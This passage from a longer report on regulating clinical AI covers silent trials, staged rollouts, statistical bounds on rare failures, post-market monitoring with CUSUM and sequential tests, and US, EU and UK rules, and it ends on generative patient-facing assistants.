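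Once doctors have confirmed the diagnoses, the hospital can also use the cases from a silent trial to validate the model locally and choose a threshold. It should then check that threshold on other cases. Local thresholds can differ a lot, as they did for Epic's second sepsis model. But a new threshold cannot fix a model that ranks patients badly, so none would have helped in Toronto, where the AUROC was 0.50.

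### What only live use reveals

A silent trial samples patients while nobody acts on the model's output. It cannot show whether doctors will trust the output too much or ignore it. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent trial also cannot directly show whether a program reduces pathologists' workload. Doctors who act on predictions can also change patients' outcomes, and the maker can collect data on those changed outcomes only by letting people use the output.

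In supervised use, doctors at a few hospitals might read each scan before seeing the model's answer. The maker records how often they change their minds and whether they were right to. This protects patients but hides some of the risk, because a doctor who has already read the scan has less opportunity to rely too heavily on the model. The maker learns about such over-reliance only when it relaxes the supervision.

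A hospital may still have much to learn about a model after a long silent trial. At the University Hospital of Zurich, McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026, *From prediction to practice*) tested a scheduling model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. In a silent trial of 5,882 appointments over 13 months, the AUROC was 0.61, down from 0.65 on held-out data, partly because the mix of appointments had changed. The model was still better than guessing, so the hospital went on to test whether reminders would help.

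Over nine months in 2023, a staff member phoned 274 high-risk patients before their appointments, while 460 others received no call. Of the patients phoned, 21.9% missed their appointments, compared with 22.0% of the others. Patients who answered the phone missed fewer appointments (18.4%) than those who did not (26.7%), but people who answer the phone may be more reliable anyway. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 6 percentage points either way. It was also only partly randomised, because high-risk patients identified on days without calls all went into the control group. Still, it tested whether a phone call would change patients' behaviour, which the silent trial could not do.

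A stepped rollout randomises the order in which hospitals start using the model. Suppose 20 hospitals join in four groups of five, three months apart. Until the last group joins, some hospitals have the model and others do not, so researchers can compare them over the same months. A before-and-after comparison would mix the model's effect with everything else that changed, such as the start of a pandemic. If patients were randomised instead of hospitals, a doctor who saw the model's flags on some scans might start to read the others differently. But patients at the same hospital tend to resemble each other, so randomising hospitals requires more patients.

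*DEPLOYR* suggests a method that takes fewer resources for models that raise an alert when a patient's score exceeds a threshold. Researchers compare patients just above the threshold with those just below it, since the two groups are nearly the same except that only the first triggers an alert. The comparison estimates the alert's effect on borderline patients, but not on those at highest risk.

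### Rare failures

Even a successful rollout may be too small to reveal a rare failure. Suppose the model fails in a fraction p of cases and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n cases is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

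p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in 300 cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. The bound is about 0.1% with no failures in 3,000 cases and about 0.16% with one.

These bounds help the maker decide how large the next stage should be. After 3,000 cases without a failure, the maker could let 1,000 more patients use the model and expect at most about one failure. But if 200 hospitals each run 10,000 scans a year after general release, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 2,000 failures a year.

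The unusual condition that looks like the lung disease on a scan affects one patient in 20,000, so a stage with 3,000 patients has an 86% chance of including nobody who has it. To have a 95% chance of including at least one such patient, the maker would need about 60,000 patients, or a year's scans from six hospitals. Someone would also have to notice that the model was wrong, which may take a biopsy or years of follow-up.

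Cases are often less independent than they look. The second silent trial in Toronto included 75 obstructed kidneys from only 28 patients, some of whom had several scans. If the model had caught all 75, the formula would give an upper bound of 4% on its miss rate. But if the model always gets a patient's images either all right or all wrong, there are effectively only 28 cases, and the bound is about 10%.

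The bound also applies to the next stage only if the new cases resemble those already seen. Early sites are often hospitals the maker knows well or that have good equipment. Suppose the model never fails on scans from new scanners but fails on 1% of scans from old ones, and old scanners supply 5% of scans at the early sites and 60% at later ones. The maker would have a 22% chance of seeing no failures in its first 3,000 cases. In that case, it would report an upper bound of 0.1%, although the failure rate at the later hospitals would be 0.6%.

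Choosing the early hospitals at random would make this less likely, though a random sample of only four can still be unrepresentative. A maker that already suspects old scanners are a problem can count their scans separately. The 3,000 cases would include only about 150 such scans, which supports a bound no tighter than 2%, and the maker could add a hospital with more old scanners before expanding further. A trial that runs only in summer has a similar problem, because it includes few patients with flu.

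### Staged permits for automated cars

California uses stages like these in its permits for automated cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without a driver, and a third for deployment to the public. A separate state commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers.

The safety driver, like the doctor in supervised use, protects people but also hides some failures. When the driver takes over early, the company cannot observe what the car would have done next and has to estimate it by simulation.

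In August 2023 the state commission allowed the company Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet. On 2 October a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had struck and thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so the suspension in effect returned it to the first stage.

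Ordinary clearance of a medical device has no comparable steps. The FDA can limit a research study to certain hospitals and a certain number of patients, but once it clears a device, the maker can usually sell it to any hospital in the country. Regulators also learn about a serious crash within days, while a missed case of lung disease may go undiscovered for years.

Staged permits do not remove the problem of rare failures. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. An automated fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it did no worse. Any major software update during those miles would make it unclear whether the earlier miles still counted.

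### Repeating validation at each hospital

Passing every stage once does not protect a hospital from later changes. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes repeating validation at each hospital for as long as the hospital uses the model. The maker first tests the model on at least one outside group of patients and obtains approval. Each hospital then tests it on its own past records, and where possible the maker fine-tunes it by training it further on local data.

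New rounds would start on a fixed schedule, with more frequent checks in the early months. A round would also start after an event such as a safety incident or a change of equipment, or when software that monitors the model's inputs and outputs raises an alarm. A hospital could do the testing alone, but only the maker would have the access and technical knowledge to fine-tune the model.

Hellmeier and colleagues argue that letting hospitals choose their own threshold, as Epic did with its first sepsis model, is not enough to fit a model to local patients and practice. They acknowledge that their approach is viable only where hospitals can obtain confirmed outcomes with reasonable effort. They report no trial of the proposal, and three of the four authors work for a medical device manufacturer.

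Fine-tuning at every hospital also reduces the evidence about each version of the model. If 200 hospitals use the same model and each checks 300 cases, a record without failures covers 60,000 cases. If each hospital has its own version, there are only 300 cases of direct evidence for each, and the upper bound is 1% again. Local thresholds have less of this problem, because the model's scores stay the same everywhere.

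The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommend testing AI on local data and auditing it regularly for bias, according to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026). But legal scholars from Harvard and Boston University warned that such guidance may be aspirational for many hospitals, especially small ones (OR Manager, 2025). Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* that most hospitals lack the resources for rigorous assessments of their own. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, warns in a report described by Stanford Medicine (2025) that no American health system can currently validate an algorithm once it is in use.

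Collecting enough cases takes time as well as money. A hospital that runs 1,000 scans a year, with disease in 5% of them, would need two years to find the roughly 100 diseased patients needed for a useful estimate of the lung model's sensitivity. By then, its scanner or its patients might have changed.

Hospitals could share the work. *Bridging the Gap Between Developers and Implementers in Health AI* (2025) proposes that outside organisations help hospitals with local governance and evidence. Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) describes a plan for standard labels and for testing on patients who represent a particular region. Pooling cases from similar small hospitals would shorten the two-year wait, but it relies on the hospitals really being similar. A regional test would probably miss a fault in one hospital's image files.

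Hospitals can easily detect a fault that changes how often a model flags patients, because counting flags doesn't require any diagnoses. In Toronto the model flagged every kidney, and in Grampian Mia would have recalled nearly half the women. A count of flags would have revealed either problem within days. A small hospital could run this check itself after every equipment change and rely on pooled data to estimate sensitivity. The check would still miss a fault that made the model flag the wrong patients at the usual rate.

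### Who may run a model before approval

Makers often need these early cases before they have permission to sell. In the United States, research on an unapproved model normally goes through an institutional review board, which checks the ethics of studies on people. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* states that silent studies typically qualify for a faster review, but the board must formally decide whether the system is a medical device. When doctors will act on the output and a mistake could seriously harm patients, the study generally needs FDA approval as well. In the NHS chest X-ray evaluation, the silent design let local hospital managers approve the project as a service evaluation.

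Some software needs no FDA approval because it does not count as a device. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* gives the example of programs that show doctors a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The lung model does not qualify, because American law treats software that analyses medical images as a device. It is often unclear whether other products count as devices, and UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* says that review boards therefore apply inconsistent requirements to similar models.

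Laboratories have had more freedom, as *The case for homebrew AI in diagnostic pathology* explains. Under CLIA, a 1988 law on laboratory quality, American laboratories could develop and use their own tests, including AI-based ones, without FDA approval. The FDA tried to bring many of these tests under its rules in 2024, but a federal court struck down the change in March 2025. The rules could still change, because in July 2026 two federal health agencies asked for comments on when software that interprets laboratory data counts as laboratory testing, according to Innolitics' *CMS Is Reopening the Boundary Between AI Medical-Device Software and Clinical Laboratories* (2026).

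The FDA's TEMPO pilot is also closer to a staged permit. It lets selected makers put digital devices into use before full authorisation if they collect data on safety and effectiveness. Empirical Health, a health company, reports that the agency expects to choose up to ten makers in each of four clinical areas. In February 2026, UC Health asked the government for sandboxes in which hospitals could use clinical AI under supervision with some of the usual rules relaxed (*Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes*).

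Scott Gottlieb, another former FDA commissioner, made a broader proposal in 2026, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves, so that these are neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. Three experts whom RAPS interviewed supported the plan. European device law already has a similar exemption, which lets a hospital make and use its own device if the hospital meets certain quality requirements, can justify that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, and does not transfer the device to another organisation.

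Distribution shift provides a fairly strong case for treating models that a centre develops for its own use separately. A centre that trains a model on its own patients starts with source data much closer to its deployment data than a company selling to 200 hospitals could have. It also has the records and staff to run a silent trial and repeat it. Similar data is not enough, however, and a model that the Toronto researchers had developed themselves failed because of a file format. They caught the failure in a silent trial, so a lighter framework would benefit from requiring one. The case for separate treatment also doesn't extend to a community hospital that borrows the model, since it would have different patients and probably fewer people to check it.

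A centre that builds, tests and uses its own model would be judging its own work. Jackson, Sendak and colleagues (2024), in *Regulation of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, suggest adapting the CLIA rules to clinical AI. Those rules require laboratories to be inspected and to analyse samples sent by an outside body that knows the answers. An outside body could likewise send a hospital scans whose diagnoses it already knows, although a model might read those scans well and still do badly on the hospital's own patients.

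## Monitoring after release

A successful rollout is evidence only about the hospitals and months it covered. The lung model's data can keep changing for as long as hospitals use the model, so somebody has to keep checking how well it works. This is called post-market monitoring, and it starts with choosing what to measure.

### Inputs, outputs and performance

A hospital can monitor the scans and records that go into a model, the scores and flags that come out, or the model's performance against the reference standard. Inputs and outputs are available the same day, but measuring performance requires confirmed diagnoses, which may take months.

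Input monitoring compares recent cases with the test data. With many cases, it can raise an alarm over a harmless change. Suppose the average patient in the lung model's test was 61 years old, with a standard deviation of 12 years, and this month's average is 61.5. With 10,000 patients in each group, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time, so a test at the 5% level raises an alarm, though no doctor would expect half a year of age to matter. A hospital with 500 patients that month would get no alarm from the same difference. For whole images, monitoring can instead miss a change that matters, because statistical tests may have little power when each case consists of thousands of measurements, as Dolin and colleagues point out.

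Staff can also look for individual cases that seem unusual. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (Burger, 2025) describes a way to set limits in factories without assuming that measurements follow a bell curve. Engineers take measurements from a stable period, calculate how far each lies from the median, and set a limit that only a chosen share of normal cases should exceed. If a hospital used this method on image brightness and chose 0.27%, a common level in industry, it would flag about 27 of every 10,000 normal scans.

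A locked model's pattern of outputs changes only if its inputs change. Counting flags is still useful because it filters out input changes that don't affect the outputs. But the flag rate can rise while the model is working correctly. If the share of patients with the lung disease rises from 1% to 5%, the model flags 14% of scans instead of 10.8%.

Pure concept shift, such as a broader definition of the disease, does not change the model's inputs or outputs, so monitoring can detect it only by comparing those outputs with current diagnoses.

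Even that comparison can fail if it uses the wrong measure. Wu and Apley (2026) warn in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* that the link between input and outcome can change while the error rate stays the same. The lung model made 1,000 errors on its 10,000 test scans. Suppose a new definition of the disease adds 200 patients to the 500 who had it, and the model had already flagged 100 of those 200. Those 100 false alarms become correct flags, while the other 100 patients become missed cases. The model still makes 1,000 errors, but its sensitivity falls from 90% to 79%.

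Wu and Apley use a more sensitive signal, the direction in which each new case would shift the model's parameters if the maker were refitting it. These shifts cancel out over the training data, but they generally stop cancelling out if the relationship between input and outcome changes. The method requires outcomes and access to the model's internals, and it doesn't work directly for models built from decision trees.

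| What happens | Inputs | Outputs | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients are slightly older, and the model still works | Alarm if there are many cases | Little change | No change |
| A scanner upgrade shifts the scores | Alarm if staff track image properties | Flag rate jumps | Sensitivity or specificity falls |
| The disease becomes rarer | Often too small a change to notice | Fewer flags | Fewer flags are correct, but sensitivity holds |
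| Specialists broaden the definition | No change | No change | Sensitivity falls |

### A control chart, step by step

If a screening programme runs 10,000 scans a month and 1% of the people scanned have the disease, it will see 100 ill patients each month, and the lung model is expected to miss about 10 of them.

Suppose a hospital's staff test every month, at the 5% level, whether the model is missing more patients than its usual 10. If the model has not gotten worse, each test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, and twelve independent tests have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of raising at least one. If 200 hospitals did the same, the maker would have to investigate about 120 false alarms a year. Dividing the 5% among the twelve tests would reduce the number of false alarms, but the model would then have to miss 20 patients in one month, twice the usual number, before anyone looked into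 it.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, instead adds up small excesses from month to month. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, give the standard formula:

U_i = max(0, U_(i−1) + X_i − μ₀ − K), with an alarm when U_i > H

X_i is the number of patients missed in month i, and μ₀ is the number expected while the model works properly. K is half the smallest rise that staff want to detect quickly. If they want to detect a rise from 10 to 14 missed patients a month, K is 2, so a month's count adds to the running total only if it exceeds 12. A count below 12 lowers the total, but never below zero. H is the alarm limit, here 8.

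| Month | Patients missed | Missed minus 12 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | +2 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | +3 | 5 |
| 5 | 13 | +1 | 6 |
| 6 | 15 | +3 | 9 (alarm) |

None of these months has the 16 or more missed patients needed to fail a monthly test at the 5% level. But the last four months together have 57 missed patients, compared with an expected 40.

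With these settings, the chart would raise a false alarm about once every 13 years on average. It would take about five months to detect a lasting rise to 14 missed patients a month. With a lower limit, it would detect the rise sooner but raise false alarms more often.

The choice of the baseline, μ₀, also matters. Franck and colleagues note that quality engineers use a target or an estimate from an initial period, while programs for detecting drift in machine learning most often use the average of all observations so far. With a running average, a slow decline in performance raises the baseline along with the errors, so the chart may take much longer to reach its limit.

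For models that give a probability, Franck and colleagues propose a CUSUM chart for calibration. It compares how likely each outcome would be if the predictions were right with how likely it would be if they were wrong in a specified way. For example, if the true odds were twice what the model predicts, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% would have a true risk of 33%. If the patient has the event, the chart adds ln(0.33/0.20), or 0.51. Otherwise it subtracts 0.18. The chart needs only predictions and outcomes, so a hospital could run one on a product whose inner workings are secret.

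### Tests that allow repeated looks

A CUSUM will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Some sequential tests limit the chance of ever raising one, however often staff check the results.

One such test for the lung model starts with a score of 1. For each ill patient the model misses, staff multiply the score by 14%/10%, or 1.4. For each one it finds, they multiply by 86%/90%, or about 0.956. If the model really misses 10% of ill patients, the average multiplier is

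0.10 × 1.4 + 0.90 × 0.956 = 1

so on average the score doesn't grow. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the score will ever reach 20 to one in 20. Staff can look after every patient and raise an alarm at 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the product's whole life.

That protection makes the test slower. After the six months in the table, the score is only 8.4. If the model misses 14 patients in each of the next two months, the score passes 20 in month eight, two months after the CUSUM's alarm. The delay is longer if the model works well for two years first, because the score shrinks to a tiny fraction and would then take about two more years at the higher miss rate to reach 20. The CUSUM avoids this by never falling below zero. Staff can shorten the wait by starting a new test every few months and giving each a share of the 5%.

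The guarantee also assumes that each ill patient's chance of being missed is at most 10%, whatever happened to earlier patients. A harmless seasonal rise in difficult cases would break this assumption. Tests of this kind repeatedly raised alarms on the real forecasting data described earlier, so broken assumptions are a practical concern.

Most hospitals would want to monitor several measures and groups of patients at once, which further raises the chance of a false alarm. Dolin and colleagues point to two methods, SAFFRON and e-BH, that limit the expected share of alarms that are false across many tests.

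### Late and missing diagnoses

A hospital that runs 500 scans a month at the same 1% prevalence sees five ill patients a month. It needs 20 months to see the 100 that the large programme sees in one, or 32 months if a diagnosis takes a year to confirm. The CUSUM above needs about 500 ill patients to detect a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 14%, which would take this hospital more than eight years.

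The usual form of the test can hide this weakness. For a model with performance M₀ at release and M₁ now, Dolin and colleagues test

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ against H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

where τ is the largest drop that doctors would accept. The test presumes that the model is still good enough until the data prove otherwise, whereas a non-inferiority test before approval presumes the opposite. Suppose τ is zero and the small hospital checks its first 30 ill patients at the 5% level. If the share of missed patients has doubled to 20%, the test still has a 61% chance of raising no alarm. A hospital should therefore report how large a decline its test could have detected, as well as whether there was an alarm.

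Pooling results from 20 such hospitals would provide 100 ill patients a month. But pooling assumes the model works about equally well at all of them. If one hospital's miss rate doubles, the pooled rate rises only from 10% to 10.5%.

Some ill patients are never diagnosed, because doctors investigate patients the model flags but may send the others home. In the screening programme, suppose doctors confirm all 90 ill patients whom the model flags, and three of the ten it missed come back with symptoms within a year. The model then appears to have found 90 of 93 ill patients, or 97%, when its true sensitivity is 90%. If its true sensitivity falls to 80% and missed patients come back at the same rate, it appears to have found 80 of 86, or 93%, so a ten-point decline is measured as about four points.

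A hospital could correct for this by fully examining a random sample of people the model did not flag. Only about one in 900 of them is ill, so a sample of 1,000 would include about one missed patient. The hospital could examine fewer people by sampling more heavily from those whose scores fell just below the threshold and giving the others more weight in the analysis. This works if everyone's chance of selection is known and greater than zero.

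Another remedy is to use a faster substitute for the final diagnosis, such as a second radiologist's opinion within a week. This relies on the substitute agreeing with the final diagnosis as often as it used to, but if the model misreads a new kind of scan, the radiologist might misread it too.

### Warnings that prevent the event

Treatment can make a good model look bad. Suppose a hospital uses a model to warn staff about patients who are about to deteriorate. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without extra care. The model flags 180 patients, including 90 of those 100. Staff treat everyone it flags, and treatment prevents deterioration in 60% of the 90.

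| | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 90 of 180 | 36 of 180 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 10 of 820 | 10 of 820 |
| Share of flags that appear correct | 50% | 20% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 90% | 78% |

The model flags the same patients in both columns. If treatment prevented every event among them, the model's apparent sensitivity would be zero. Retraining on these records could make things worse, because the new model would learn to associate the warning signs with good outcomes. The staff might then stop giving the care that kept those patients well.

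The cleanest remedy is to withhold a random share of warnings and see what happens to those patients. An ethics committee would have to accept that some of them may miss useful care, so the method suits models whose benefit is still in doubt. It is also slow, since withholding one warning in ten would give this hospital only 18 such patients, about nine of whom would deteriorate.

The hospital could instead use flagged patients whom staff did not treat. Suppose staff treat 80% of flagged patients with a fever and 50% of those without. Each untreated patient with a fever then counts as five patients, and each untreated patient without one counts as two, so that together they represent everyone the model flagged. This assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome. If staff treated the patients who looked worst, and nobody recorded how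 they looked, the untreated patients were healthier and the estimate is too low. The method also fails for any kind of patient whom staff always treat.

A third possibility is to measure something that treatment can't alter. This is possible for the lung model because treatment after the scan doesn't change whether the patient had the disease at the time, so a biopsy taken before treatment is still a fair reference standard. It isn't possible for a model that predicts death within a year, because treatment can change whether the patient dies.

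### From alarm to repair

In the screening programme, the CUSUM raised its alarm in month six. Staff need to check the data before blaming the model, since a clerk might have entered a batch of old diagnoses at once or a laboratory might have changed its test. They then need records detailed enough to locate the problem. The IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft dated 7 April, suggests logging each input, output and model version, with the time and setting. It also advises makers to make sure they can tell a fault in the model from a fault in the surrounding software.

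Suppose the programme uses its logs to group the 400 ill patients of the last four months by scanner software. The model missed 23 of the 80 patients (29%) scanned with a new software version and 34 of the 320 (11%) scanned with older versions. It still works about as well as before on the older versions, so the programme can restrict it to those and have radiologists read the other scans unaided. The programme should also recheck unflagged scans from scanners running the new version, because some of those patients may have an undiagnosed illness.

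Rollback, or returning to an earlier version of the model, is the natural response when the maker's own update caused the fault, provided the maker kept the old version and the hospital's systems can still run it. It might not help here, because the earlier version might perform just as badly on the new images.

The lasting fix is probably to retrain the model or set a separate threshold for the new software. The maker's change plan determines whether it can release that fix without a new application. The plan described earlier requires 150 ill patients for each new type of scanner. The new software supplies about 20 ill patients a month, so if the programme applies the same test to it, collecting enough patients would take seven or eight months, and the restriction would have to stay in place until then.

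If nobody can find the cause, or the errors are spread across every scanner and hospital, the remaining option is to withdraw the model. The IMDRF's draft advises makers to tell hospitals the reasons and timetable for ending support, and to offer alternatives where possible. A hospital that depends on the model may need an alternative because it may no longer employ enough radiologists to read every scan.

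### What the law requires

US reporting rules mainly cover individual events. A maker generally has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, or about a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker. A maker that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must generally report that within ten working days.

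The reporting rules suit devices that fail in obvious ways, such as a pump that stops. A model with 90% sensitivity misses one in ten ill patients even when it works as intended, so a single missed patient is weak evidence of a fault. Only someone who counts missed patients would notice a rise from 10 a month to 14, and the rules don't require every hospital to count them.

Under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can order a manufacturer to study a particular device after release. But according to *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), the agency has said that this authority is limited and that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much.

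Article 72 of the EU AI Act imposes a broader duty. The provider of a high-risk AI system must set up monitoring in proportion to the risk and include a monitoring plan in its technical documentation. Throughout the AI system's lifetime, the provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The data may come from the organisations that use the system. A provider that already monitors its products under European device law may add these tasks to its existing monitoring. Article 72 sets no sample size, frequency or alarm threshold, so a provider could formally comply with monitoring too weak to detect a serious decline in performance. For medical devices, the duty starts only in August 2028.

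European device law already requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents that are not individually serious, if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. This requirement is better suited to detecting a gradual decline in performance than a rule about single events, but someone must first recognise a missed diagnosis as an incident.

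The IMDRF's April draft goes into more detail than any of these laws but states that it is neither regulation nor guidance. It suggests that makers set alarm conditions in advance, such as a lasting fall in a safety-critical measure or a large gap between groups of patients, but gives no numbers for them. It also suggests tracking how often doctors overrule a device, because frequent overruling may point to a problem even when the technical measures look normal.

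According to the draft, the maker is legally responsible for monitoring but may depend on hospitals for much of the data. The draft advises makers to consider how to share the monitoring tasks and explain them to users. This dependence is a weakness in all these rules, because the small hospital in the example might never confirm enough diagnoses for the maker to analyse.

### Evidence from recalls and monitoring in practice

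Adverse-event reports and recalls provide little evidence about how often models' performance declines. Babic and colleagues examined the FDA's reports on about 950 AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and concluded that the reporting system was insufficient for assessing the devices' safety and effectiveness. A model may have no reports because it worked well, or because its users never connected a late diagnosis with a scan it failed to flag.

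Recalls have the same problem because they happen only when somebody notices a fault. Some may also have been for hardware faults unrelated to a model. The recall rate of about 5% in Windecker and colleagues' survey could therefore be higher or lower than the share of models whose performance had fallen.

Few makers seem to have planned checks for such declines. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release. They say that checks after release are often manual and sporadic, and rely on averages that can hide a decline in one group of patients. Some makers may have private plans that the review could not count.

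The hospital case studies suggest that simple monitoring can work. A monthly recall rate was enough to reveal the effect of the software upgrade in Grampian. Tracking calibration would probably have given an earlier warning than tracking AUROC for the deterioration and sepsis systems that researchers followed after deployment. But in all these cases researchers analysed the data as part of a study, so the cases provide little evidence of what an ordinary hospital would catch.

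Monitoring infrastructure may improve. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that regulators have no central way to track the more than 1,600 authorised products, but that the FDA has commissioned a system for monitoring AI devices after release.

### Could monitoring replace review?

In October 2025, the radiology company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to move part of its oversight from before release to afterwards. The petition concerned software that marks or assesses suspicious areas on scans, or sorts urgent cases. The FDA listed four types of device it would cover, including software for lesions that might be cancer. According to the American College of Radiology, a maker with at least one cleared device of this kind could have launched a similar one without a 510(k) notification, within certain limits, if it monitored the new device after release.

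Harrison.ai argues in *Closing the AI innovation gap* that the aim was to give doctors more comprehensive diagnostic help without reducing safeguards, since makers would also have had duties on transparency and training. The company would have gained commercially, but its argument has some merit. A test before release can't measure performance on data that don't exist yet, and delay can also harm patients. If a new version would find four more ill patients a month in the screening programme, 48 more would be missed during a year of review.

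That calculation assumes that the new version is better, which the review is meant to establish. If it is worse by the same amount, the programme misses four more patients a month until someone notices. The CUSUM takes about five months to raise an alarm, so if diagnoses arrive a year late, the fault will have lasted about 17 months and led to 68 missed patients. Neither a test before release nor a silent trial exposes anyone to the model's errors.

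The RSNA, an American society of radiologists, accepted that the petition had identified real problems but opposed the exemption as inadequate and potentially harmful. The American College of Radiology set out conditions in case the FDA granted the exemption, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*. These conditions included narrower eligibility and more information for the FDA about exempt devices and whether their makers were complying.

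The FDA denied the exemption request for radiology AI devices on 1 April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency cited the varying performance of such devices, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after release. The agency also rejected the idea that a maker's earlier clearance is a good guide to its next product. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* quotes it as saying that clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in the processes behind the cleared device. The FDA suggested that makers use change plans to achieve some of the same aims.

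Refusing the petition seems right on present evidence. The petition proposed replacing review with monitoring, but few products have a public monitoring plan, and many hospitals have too few ill patients to detect a moderate decline in performance within a year. The case for replacing review with monitoring would be stronger for devices whose errors are discovered within days and do little harm.

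Coleman and Pencina consider review before release necessary but not sufficient, and want extra monitoring only for devices that are both risky and unpredictable, meaning that they may give different outputs for the same input. For some of these devices, they propose that makers periodically repeat the original test, perhaps with added data from hospitals, and wait longer between tests if the results stay stable. Repeating the original test would detect changes in the model but not changes in the data it receives, because a locked model gives the same answers to the same test scans every time, however badly it does on a new scanner. The lung model might not qualify for extra monitoring at all. Their proposal to compare results across hospitals that use the same device would be more useful for detecting distribution shift.

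Britain plans to combine early access with closer monitoring. A national commission recommended in September 2026 that new models start under close supervision and earn fuller authorisation through performance in real use, according to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), published by the MHRA, the country's medicines and devices regulator. The commission also wants monitoring throughout a device's life. It proposed ways for makers to report declining performance, as well as fines for those that break the law, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. In research for the commission, 65% of respondents thought surveillance after release needed to improve.

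The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Carrying them out will require staff and systems that acceptance alone does not provide. *Regulating AI in healthcare*, a commentary from the BMJ Group, had already said it was unclear whether Britain's regulatory capacity could keep pace as the NHS moved from small pilots to wider use.

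## Generative models with open-ended inputs

The lung model takes a scan and returns a score, so its maker knows what form every input and output will have. A generative model can accept anything a person types, often with images, and it answers in ordinary language. Regulators have little experience with such products. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Whether that is correct depends on what counts as such a device, because the FDA had cleared UpDoc in December 2025. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol.

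### An assistant for heart patients

Suppose a company sells an assistant whose intended use is to explain discharge instructions to patients who have gone home after treatment for chest pain. Patients type questions and can attach a photo, for example of a pill packet. The company rents a foundation model, a large general-purpose language model, from a supplier and adds its own instructions and filters.

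Before release, the company writes 1,000 test questions. A message that mentions three of 50 common symptoms and two of 100 common drugs could combine them in about 97 million ways, before any differences in wording. No two scans are alike either, but the maker of the lung model could still get a fair estimate of the average error from a random sample of old scans. The company can't sample old messages because nobody has used the assistant yet.

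The messages also depend on the assistant's replies. If it asks how long the pain lasted, the patient answers that question, but otherwise the patient may write about something else. Conversations recorded with one version therefore cannot fully test the next, because the patient would have typed something different after the first reply that differed.

The same message can also get different replies at different times, so the model is not locked in the FDA's 2019 sense, even if nobody changes it. If the assistant leaves out a needed warning in one of every 20 replies to a certain question, the company would have to ask that question 59 times for a 95% chance of seeing the omission.

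Acceptance criteria are harder to write because a question can have many good answers. When a patient asks what to do if the pain returns, one good reply might start with when to call an ambulance, and another with a question about whether the patient has pain now. Experts may disagree about which replies are acceptable. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts, but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful. If the heart company promises that 95% of replies will be acceptable, graders could similarly disagree about whether it has kept that promise.

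Patients will also find new uses for the assistant. One might ask whether to take a double dose of blood thinner after missing a day, and another might describe her husband's chest pain. The lung model can read the scanner type from the image file and refuse a scan outside its operating conditions, but the assistant has to work out from the message whether the question is within its scope. Refusing to answer can also do harm, for example if the husband needs an ambulance.

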